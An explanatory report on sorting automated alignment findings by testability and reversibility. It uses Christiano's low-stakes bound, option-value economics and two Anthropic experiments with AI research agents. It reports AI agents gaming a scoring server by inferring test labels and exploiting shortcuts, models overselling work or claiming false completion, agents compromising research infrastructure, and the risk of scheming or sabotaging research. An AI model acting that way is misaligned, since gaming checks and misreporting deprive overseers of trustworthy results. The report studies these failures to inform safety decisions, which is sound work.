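# Weighing testability against reversibility when trusting automated alignment findings

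## What is being sorted, and by which two properties

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. It includes training methods that make a model more honest, tests for dangerous behaviour, monitors that watch a model while it works, and arguments about whether a new model is safe to release. In automated alignment research, AI agents propose, run or judge this work. An agent is a language model that can act on a computer over many steps, writing code, launching experiments, reading the results and picking what to try next.

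Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan to automate alignment research in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). His team would build a roughly human-level alignment researcher, hand it as many of their own tasks as possible, and then ask it how to align systems far more capable than people. The aim is to speed up safety work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI labour could make AI systems rapidly more capable while safety work still waits for a small number of slow humans. Automating safety work would relieve that shortage, but agents can produce findings faster than people can check them. Somebody then has to decide which findings people should spend their limited time checking and which a laboratory may act on straight away.

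### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Leading means the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas that Anthropic measured. The share that Claude led was under 1% in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The 26% figure is itself partly an automated finding, because, according to the same report, Claude studied how staff and agents carried out about 15,000 tasks drawn from Anthropic's internal records, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation.

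OpenAI uses a different measure, the share of research tasks its agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share was an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the rise may not come from better agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

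These figures cover AI research in general, and alignment is a small part of it. Reuters reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the computing power it used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it classified work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally. Outside confirmation is limited. The independent evaluator METR spent part of the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

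### Why the unit is the claim

It would be natural to sort research papers, since papers are what researchers write and reviewers read. The trouble is that one paper usually mixes statements of very different kinds. Suppose an agent writes up a new method for training honesty. The paper might contain four claims:

- The method raised a model's score on an honesty benchmark by ten points.
- The benchmark tracks honesty, as opposed to a habit of sounding candid.
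- The gain will carry over to a model ten times larger.
- A company that adopts the method can switch off one of its older safeguards.

Anyone with the code can re-run the benchmark overnight. Testing whether the benchmark tracks honesty takes new experiments, preferably run by someone who doubts that it does. The prediction about the larger model can't be tested until that model exists. The company may learn only after something has gone wrong that the safeguard was still needed. A single verdict on the paper could lead readers to trust the advice about the safeguard because the measurement is solid. The smallest unit worth sorting is therefore a claim, meaning one statement that a decision can rest on.

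There is also some reason to expect an agent's mistakes to cluster in particular claims. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models that oversell their work, play down problems, and say they have finished when they stopped early, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measured rate. But if it is roughly right, an agent's paper is more likely to be wrong about what the work achieved than about a simple count.

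Each item to be sorted is a claim together with the decision somebody uses it to make. A team might use the claim "This method raises honesty scores" to choose next week's experiment, or a company might use it to decide how to train a model that millions of people will use. The same test applies in both cases, but the consequences of being wrong differ.

Human review and deployment caution are two protections against false claims. In human review, people check a claim before anyone relies on it, which lowers the chance of relying on a false one. Deployment caution means limiting, staging or delaying what people do based on the claim, which reduces the damage if it is false. Both take time, and there are few reviewers.

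### Testability

Testability is whether people can test a claim, and how quickly, directly and safely they can do so. A claim can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

Much alignment work can be tested by running an experiment or checking a proof. For some claims there is only argument, where, as Carlsmith describes it, people think, disagree and settle on a view without later learning whether they were right. Claims about how systems far more capable than today's will reason can't be tested until someone builds such systems.

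The speed of a test matters because it affects the detection delay, the time between relying on a false claim and learning that it is false. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists here because they can inspect and alter a model directly, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Carlsmith notes a possible exception. If ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, turned out to produce scheming (an AI covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), researchers would have to try many versions of that stage, and each try could be very expensive. If a test takes three months, researchers will need at least that long to discover an error unless something goes visibly wrong sooner, and even an hour-long test shortens the delay only if somebody runs it.

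Tests differ in how directly they measure what matters. Researchers usually test a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property they care about. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the common proxies: honesty evaluations, experiments on "model organisms" (models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw), and probes that read a model's internal signals. Someone must then judge what the proxy result implies about the real property. A held-out test, which the testers keep hidden from whoever developed the method, guards against a method that only fits the known questions, but it still measures the proxy. For example, a model that has learned what honest answers look like to a grader will pass the hidden questions too.

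A test may also be unsafe to run. The most direct way to learn whether a model would misuse access to a company's computers is to give it the access and watch. This is reasonable with a weak model in a sealed environment, but with a very capable model the test could itself cause an accident. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues hold that alignment lacks the safe trial and error that other sciences depend on.

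Speed is the easiest of the four to see, and so the easiest to overrate. A benchmark that returns a score in ten minutes makes a claim look well tested even when the benchmark measures something else. Ten more runs would make the score more precise without correcting that mistake.

### Reversibility

Reversibility is how far people can undo the effects of relying on a false claim once they know about the error. It too has parts that can vary independently.

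Rolling back the system is the most familiar form of reversal. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually restore the previous version, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because anyone may have kept a copy.

Stopping a system does not repair the harm it has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which it trained models and later restored it with tighter restrictions. A shutdown like that stops further intrusions but does not undo earlier ones. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model within the hour if it gives bad medical advice, but this does not help a patient who has already followed the advice.

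The remaining part, which is easy to overlook, is whether people can find and redo whatever was built on the claim. Suppose an agent reports that a filter removes deceptive examples from training data, and a team trains a model on the filtered data. That model then grades other models' answers, and the grades are used in further training. If the filter turns out not to work, replacing it takes a minute. But finding every later model affected by its mistakes requires records of which results depended on which, and redoing the work may mean repeating whole training runs.

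Automation makes this harder by producing more results. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. An early error could therefore undermine all the later evidence, long after the original system was retired.

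### Sorting by how people check the work

Two existing ways of sorting alignment work are the most useful here, and both deal with checking. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy task, which lacks clear criteria. An example is judging what an experiment implies for the safety of a different model. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down the rule. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists accepted without supporting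 evidence.

Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy ones. In automated red teaming, an agent attacks a model to provoke bad behaviour. Counting the successful attacks looks crisp, but the count depends on fuzzy choices the agent has already made: which behaviours to look for, what setting to build so that they might appear, and how to interpret what the model did. The claim "red teaming found no serious problems" depends on all of those choices, which is one more reason to break a report into separate claims.

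Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first kind aims to improve a number, and people judge it by whether an exact measure went up or down. Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on its coding tests is alignment work of this kind. The second kind, normal science, has no single deciding number, but experiments keep correcting people's interpretations. Carlsmith's examples include a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models further on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. People can dispute why that happened and test each explanation's predictions with further experiments. The third kind is conceptual research, which people must judge without experiments or formal proof. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to supervise AI systems through debate was conceptual research when it appeared.

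Work belongs in the conceptual group when there is no test for it, however deep the thinking. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because others could check its predictions. Work can also change groups, as some ideas about supervision did when better models let researchers test what had been purely theoretical. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating research that experiments can check and more worried about conceptual research, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

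Both schemes concern testability, meaning how somebody would find out that a piece of work is wrong. Neither covers the harm an error could do before then. A false measurement showing a drop in cheating does little harm if a team has only used it to pick the next experiment, but it could do a great deal if the company has taken it as grounds to remove the monitor from agents with access to its systems. The harm from mistaken conceptual work varies just as widely, from some wasted effort on a research proposal to a possible disaster if the mistake is in an argument that a powerful model is safe. Carlsmith discusses stakes separately from the three kinds, noting that developers can try again after a failed training run but may get no second attempt after a flawed safety case for a dangerous model.

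The two properties go together in extreme cases. An overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence to judge how likely a new model is to be safe, is hard to test, and getting it wrong can have very serious consequences. One property would be enough to sort claims like this and their opposites, but mixed claims need both. The examples below are invented, and each pairs a claim with a decision. The rows combine four questions into one, so a claim with a fast but indirect test belongs in the lower row.

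| | Error is easy to undo | Error is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick, direct and safe to test** | "This training change lowers cheating on this set of coding tasks." A team uses the claim to choose its next experiment. | "This file contains none of our held-out test questions." A laboratory publishes the file, and nobody can make the questions secret again. |
| **Slow, indirect or dangerous to test** | "A second monitor catches rare sabotage that the first one misses." A company runs both and can switch the second one off. | "The next model is not scheming." A company puts the model in charge of its research. |

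Few automated findings have reached deployment so far, so there is little record of what happens when a laboratory acts on a false one. Some of the cases below therefore concern claims that people made, or that came out of ordinary company testing. This difference matters little for judging reversibility, because withdrawing a model takes the same steps whoever made the mistake. It may matter more for judging how quickly mistakes are detected. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents on human approval concentrates the agents' errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. If so, an agent's mistake may stay hidden longer than a human's.

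## How test speed and reversibility combine in a decision

How much a slow test matters depends on how much damage a mistake can do before the test is finished. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expressed this as a formula in 2021, in work on "low-stakes alignment". Christiano was writing about an AI system that makes a long series of decisions, not about research findings, but the formula includes quantities closely related to test speed and reversibility.

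### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long time matters. Answering customers' questions about delivery dates is plausibly low-stakes. When customers start asking about something new, the model may answer badly for a while. Its developers collect the bad answers and retrain it, and the average recovers. This works only if the system can't do something drastic, such as corrupting the training process or seizing control of resources, before the retraining takes effect.

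The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what has happened.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the system to do almost as well as a fully aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps running.

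Christiano measures the value of each decision assuming that every later decision is good. If good decisions can repair the damage next week, only a week's worth of damage counts towards ρ, whereas permanent damage counts in full. So ρ is large when a mistake is hard to undo, and k is large when people are slow to correct it.

The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before the first correction reaches it. It is the same for a system that can do 1 unit of damage per decision and is retrained after 100 decisions as for one that can do 100 units per decision and is retrained after every decision. Suppose ρ = 1 and k = 100. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound over a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or a tenth of a unit per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the bound is 10,000 units, which is the most damage the system could do anyway, so the bound guarantees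 nothing. If ρk is as large as everything at stake, the system may destroy it all before the first correction, leaving no chance to recover over later decisions.

Christiano acknowledged some gaps in the argument. The square-root bound has been proven only for convex training problems, a class that excludes neural networks, though he expected something similar to hold for them. The bound also requires a training signal that scores decisions correctly, and for some decisions nobody learns the true score for years.

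Christiano also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety. If safeguards forced every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, no single decision could do much harm. But if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still get steadily worse, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody recognises.

### From a system's decisions to research claims

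In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) applied Christiano's idea to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Their hypothetical agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner, and they keep training it while it works.

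To argue that this is low-stakes, Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging a piece of research without getting caught would take some minimum number of bad actions. If training keeps the agent's error rate low enough, the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run, even if every error is as harmful as possible. The resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the argument would fail if separate runs coordinated. The debates might also never catch a long series of statements that are subtly misleading but not technically false.

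They also add a term to Christiano's bound in a footnote. If training never removes all the errors, and a fraction ε′ of decisions stays wrong, the shortfall becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term grows linearly with T, so its average per decision stays constant. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a persistent error rate of 1%, the added term is a tenth of the original one after a million decisions, and the two are equal after 100 million. This agrees with Christiano's warning, since faster retraining lowers k but does not fix errors that the training signal misses.

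The low-stakes argument is harder to apply to a research claim than to a decision by a deployed system. Resetting the datacentre does not erase a paper that has already been released. Retraining the agent may improve its next paper, but people will keep relying on the old one until somebody finds out that it is wrong. The relevant delay is therefore the detection delay, which can be much longer than the time between training updates. ρ also depends on the decision that the claim supports.

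A few bad choices average out among the thousands of small ones a laboratory makes in its research, but averaging may not help with rare decisions such as putting a new model in charge of that research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a laboratory can't count on safe trial and error for such decisions. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when stakes are high, since a few errors could be enough to cause disaster and retraining might come too late. They still think some important uses could count as low-stakes, including alignment research by early, carefully contained systems.

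### A simple model of one claim

For a single claim, it helps to distinguish between the ordinary harm of relying on it if it is false and the harm that nobody can undo. The model below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

A team starts relying on a claim that is false with probability p. Relying on it does no harm if it is true, but if it is false, the team loses r per week, in wasted experiments or worse products, until one of two things happens. Either somebody discovers the error, at a rate of μ per week, or the error causes an irreversible harm of size L, at a rate of h per week. Without the possibility of irreversible harm, the average detection delay would be 1/μ weeks.

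The chance that neither has happened after t weeks is e^(−(h + μ)t), which makes the average duration 1/(h + μ) weeks. The running cost is therefore r/(h + μ) on average. The probability that harm comes before discovery is h/(h + μ), because each event comes first in proportion to its rate. Multiplying that by L and adding the two parts gives:

Expected loss = p(r + hL)/(h + μ)

Without irreversible harm, h is zero and the formula reduces to pr/μ, which is the chance of error (p) times the weekly loss (r) times the average delay (1/μ). This closely resembles Christiano's ρk.

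Suppose a team uses claim A, "this training change lowers cheating on our coding tasks", to choose its experiments. The claim has a 30% chance of being false. If it is false, it causes a loss of 10 units a week, and somebody finds the error after about a week. The error can't cause irreversible harm. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10/1 = 3 units.

Claim B might be "this model will not sabotage our research if we reduce monitoring". It is much more likely to be true, with only a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, relying on it causes a loss of only 2 per week, but the error takes 50 weeks on average to discover (μ = 0.02), and an irreversible harm of size 10,000 occurs at a rate of 0.005 per week. The team would rely on the false claim for an average of 40 weeks before either the discovery or the harm, losing 80 in that time, with a one-in-five chance that the harm comes first. The expected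 loss is 0.05 × (80 + 2,000) = 104. The irreversible harm accounts for 100 of this, although it has only a 1% chance of happening.

### Review and caution are different tools

Reviewing A can do slightly more good than reviewing B, even though B's expected loss is about 35 times A's, because review helps only to the extent that reviewers can find the error. A is quick to test, so suppose reviewers catch 80% of the cases in which it is false. That lowers p and reduces the expected loss by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. B predicts behaviour that reviewers have no good way to observe, so suppose they catch only 2% of its errors. That reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × 104, or about 2.1.

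Deploying cautiously changes other parts of the formula. Suppose the company removes monitoring from only some of its agents, and this halves the rate at which the irreversible harm arrives. B's expected loss then falls from 104 to 60. A's expected loss stays the same because A had no irreversible harm.

| Change | Saving on claim A | Saving on claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Review catches 80% of A's errors, or 2% of B's | 2.4 | 2.1 |
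| Halve the weekly running cost (r) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Halve the rate of irreversible harm (h) | 0 | 44 |
| Halve the size of irreversible harm (L) | 0 | 50 |
| Double the speed of discovery (μ) | 1.5 | 46 |

Halving the size of the harm helps more than halving its rate, because a lower rate also leaves more time in which the harm could still occur. Doubling the speed of discovery is about as good for B as caution is. Faster discovery comes from building a better test or watching more closely after the decision, which are both different from reviewing a finding before use or limiting its use. A staged release can both limit the damage and give people something to observe.

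How review compares with caution depends on how well reviewers can check claims like B. They would have to catch 42% of B's errors to save 44. If a new method made that possible, review would save as much as this form of caution, and an organisation could sensibly do both. The model leaves out the time reviewers spend and the benefits that caution delays. A later section covers how to divide limited review hours among many claims.

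### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes constant rates, so an error that has stayed hidden for a year is as likely to be found next week as a new one. In practice, people often look hardest at the start and then stop. The formula also assumes that all losses stop as soon as the error is found, although somebody may still have to trace and redo whatever was built on the claim. Finally, it treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100. People who would find the larger loss unbearable should give it more weight.

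A more serious problem is that some errors are much easier to discover than others. Suppose half of the possible errors in B are discovered at twice the original rate (μ = 0.04) and the other half are impossible to discover (μ = 0). The average discovery rate is still 0.02, but the expected loss rises from 104 to 289 because the undetectable errors always end in the irreversible harm. If training on human approval shifts agents' errors towards those that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the average detection delay for past errors would make claims like B look much safer than they are.

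The model also applies to one claim at a time. Judgements that combine several claims are harder because the claims may be false for the same reason. Overall safety assessments should address that problem.

Slowing the harm also has limits. If the irreversible harm in B arrives after about a week (h = 1), the expected loss is about 490. Halving the rate of harm lowers the loss only to 481, because two weeks is still far less than the year or so that discovery takes. Doubling the speed of discovery helps just as little. The remaining options are to make the harm smaller, catch the error before relying on the claim, or wait to act.

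### When it pays to wait

Economists have studied that last option for half a century. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article that year, considered irreversible projects whose future benefits are uncertain. The standard example is wild land that its owner could develop now or later. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that an analyst who uses today's best estimates and overlooks the possibility of better information later will be biased towards developing too early.

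Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics in its simplest form. A decision-maker who will learn the truth before choosing can pick the best action in each possible case, so their expected payoff is the average of the best payoffs across cases. Someone who has to choose without learning the truth can only pick the single action with the highest average payoff. The first expected payoff is never lower than the second, and the difference is the value of the information, which environmental economists call quasi-option value.

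Suppose a company is considering an irreversible step based on a claim that has a 0.96 probability of being true. The step has a value of 10 if the claim is true and −200 if it is false. The expected value of acting now is 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6, so a company that had to act now or never should go ahead. The margin is thin, since the step is worth taking only if the probability is above about 0.952.

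Suppose the company can instead wait for a test that settles the question, and that waiting reduces its payoff by 1. If the claim is true, the company acts and gains 10. If it is false, the company does nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.96 × 10 − 1 = 8.6, far more than the 1.6 from acting immediately. If no test arrives, the company faces the same choice as before but has lost 1 to the delay, so waiting is worth 0.6. Fisher makes the same point about the general theory, that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime. The OECD likewise treats the chance to learn as a third necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

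Even a mediocre test can justify a delay when the possible loss is large. If the test always passes a true claim and catches a fraction s of false ones, waiting is worth 0.6 + 8s, which beats acting now when s exceeds one-eighth. But if the test measures only a poor proxy, s may be close to zero, and the company will have waited and learned almost nothing.

Reversibility can also change the answer. If the company could undo most of the damage, so that being wrong meant a loss of 20 instead of 200, acting now would be worth 8.8 and waiting for the decisive test would still be worth 8.6. The company should then act now and fix any problems afterwards. Irreversibility counts against acting now, but a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility rules out acting.

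The same idea appears in the theory of business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that firms usually can't recover what they have spent on an investment, but can often delay it while they learn about prices and costs. In their 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare the chance to invest to a financial option, because the firm has the right to invest but no obligation to, and investing uses up the right to wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on a 2005 paper by Mensink and Requate to show that this option value differs from Arrow and Fisher's, although Fisher had argued that they were the same. Arrow and Fisher's value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 8.6 − 0.6 = 8 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's measures how much better off the company is for being able to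 wait at all, compared with choosing now or never, which is 8.6 − 1.6 = 7. The recommendation is the same either way, but subtracting the wrong figure from a project's value could lead to the wrong decision.

### When learning requires acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. Several economists objected in the 1980s that sometimes the only way to learn about a project is to start it. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for doing part of the project early. For instance, exploratory drilling off the California coast shows whether there is enough oil to extract. But they think it is often more realistic to assume that learning doesn't depend on development. For example, a biologist can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down.

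Two recent models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because of this assumption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), a disaster may reveal that a new technology is harmful, and some industries may then be unable to stop using it. Whether and when a disaster occurs does not depend on how widely industries have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that the technology is safe, so society does best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly.

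*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and sooner with wider use. Suppose that adopting a system everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 per period, and that the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the current period but shows whether the system is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful system, the next period adds 0.54 on average after discounting, for a gain of 0.34 over the two periods. If society can't withdraw it, full adoption loses 0.38 over the two periods. In Gans's model, learning by use can justify accepting an expected loss at first, and the case is stronger when adoption is reversible.

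Some alignment claims can be tested before anyone relies on them, but others may not be. Researchers can test whether a monitor catches sabotage by planting sabotage in a sealed environment. They may not be able to learn how millions of people will respond to a change in a model's manner until some of them have used it. In such cases, it helps to ask, as Fisher and Hanemann do, how much of the project someone has to carry out to get the information. If a release to 1% of users would reveal the problem, there is no reason to start with everyone. Tewari (2026), a venture investor, models business adoption in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* and finds that a pilot is better than waiting only when the information is worth more than the pilot costs. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be tried on a small scale first.

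### When more information might justify less caution

The original result also depends on the kind of choice people face. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for projects that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise linearly with their size. Publishing a model's weights is all-or-nothing, but people can choose how many agents to run with reduced monitoring, and the risk may build up with use.

For harms that accumulate in this way, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting better information can favour either carrying on or cutting back for now. People can carry on because they will be able to adjust once they know more. But people who plan to respond to new information may end up taking larger risks later, and cutting back now gives them a cushion against those risks. In the paper's model, expecting to learn more justifies earlier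 prevention only under a fairly restrictive condition. Roughly, people's desire to save against an uncertain future must be more than twice as strong as their dislike of risk.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this condition guarantees the result but isn't required for it. They argue that the case for keeping options open holds widely and that the real exceptions are unusual. For a yes-or-no release, the dispute makes no difference. For gradual changes, it means that expecting to know more next year is not enough to show that a laboratory should hold back today. Anyone making that case would also need to show how next year's knowledge would change the laboratory's actions, and how much of the risk taken this year would remain.

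Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad's observation that a society that builds pollution controls, then learns the pollution was mostly harmless, can't instantly get its money back. With AI systems, waiting can also risk permanent harm. In the earlier example, waiting for a decisive test was worthwhile only if the expected loss from the delay was less than 8. Suppose the company is deciding whether to switch to a new monitor, and the months of testing carry a 5% chance of an irreversible loss of 200 that only the new monitor would prevent. Since the monitor probably works, the expected loss from waiting is nearly 10, which is more than 8, so the company should switch before the test is finished.

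## Two experiments in which AI agents searched for alignment methods

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents looked for better ways to train other models, and an automatic test scored each attempt. A test usually took a few hours at most, and a bad idea wasted little more than computer time. Automated findings will rarely come from more favourable conditions. Each experiment also included a trial on one of Anthropic's own Claude models, and those results were weaker or harder to interpret.

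### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment, published in April, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers study this problem in advance by using a small model in place of the people. The small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The larger model may copy the mistakes, or it may use what it learned in earlier training and outperform the small model.

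Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which the research group EleutherAI writes as:

PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right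 79.4% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had an isolated workspace and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. The agents did not have the correct labels. They sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result.

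The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code, could invent new methods, and could submit unlimited predictions. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The unlimited submissions also make the 0.97 figure weaker evidence because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, agents can use repeated scores on a test set to improve their results on that same set.

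PGR is also an average, so it doesn't show which examples the student gets wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases in which the strong model becomes confidently wrong on the examples its teacher understands least. A student could recover nearly the whole gap and still make its remaining mistakes where a human supervisor would be least able to notice them.

### Shortcuts that survived a change of data

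Some of the agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding task where the student had to judge whether programs worked, an agent ran the programs to find out. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest, or used the server's responses to infer the correct labels of individual test questions.

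None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the entries it caught and kept the main competition on the chat task because it was the hardest to game.

Researchers usually look for shortcuts by changing the data. If a model has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, testing it on photographs of cows on a beach will reveal the shortcut. Wen and colleagues included a second set of test questions for this purpose. The mathematics questions came from a harder competition than the training questions, and the coding questions were harder problems from the same collection. Yet methods that relied on shortcuts did well on the new questions too.

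The likely reason is that the researchers changed the difficulty of the questions but not the pattern the agents were using. If the most common answer to an easy problem is usually right, the same may be true of a harder one. A test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern behind it, which is difficult when nobody knows what the pattern is.

Wen and colleagues recommend trying each method on entirely different datasets. They applied two strong methods that the agents had found on the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding, because it depended heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. These results are better evidence than the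 original 0.97, because the agents had no chance to look for shortcuts in the new tasks when they developed the methods.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset about which replies people find helpful. The method uses the strong model's initial predictions to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, trains on the corrected labels, and repeats the process. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers had the model choose between two replies by answering with a single letter, and its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting its preferences would help, but they had not tried one.

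The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this disappointing trial its headline. Like Anthropic's own summary, it described the tested method as the agents' best, but the technical report gives that method's score as 0.78. Nobody has published a production test of the method that scored 0.97, though a reader of the summary could easily and mistakenly conclude that it had failed one.

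The production trial was a cheap safeguard for a company deciding how to train its models. Before anyone relied on the method, the trial showed that it did nothing. Adopting the method because of its laboratory score and finding this out later could have been costly.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second experiment, published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had a broader aim. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The paper appears to have a later version with a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Two of the paper's three authors had also worked on the April experiment.

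For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and spent about half an hour training a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result on a leaderboard all five agents could read. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

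The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which heavily penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If a method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

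| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
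| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
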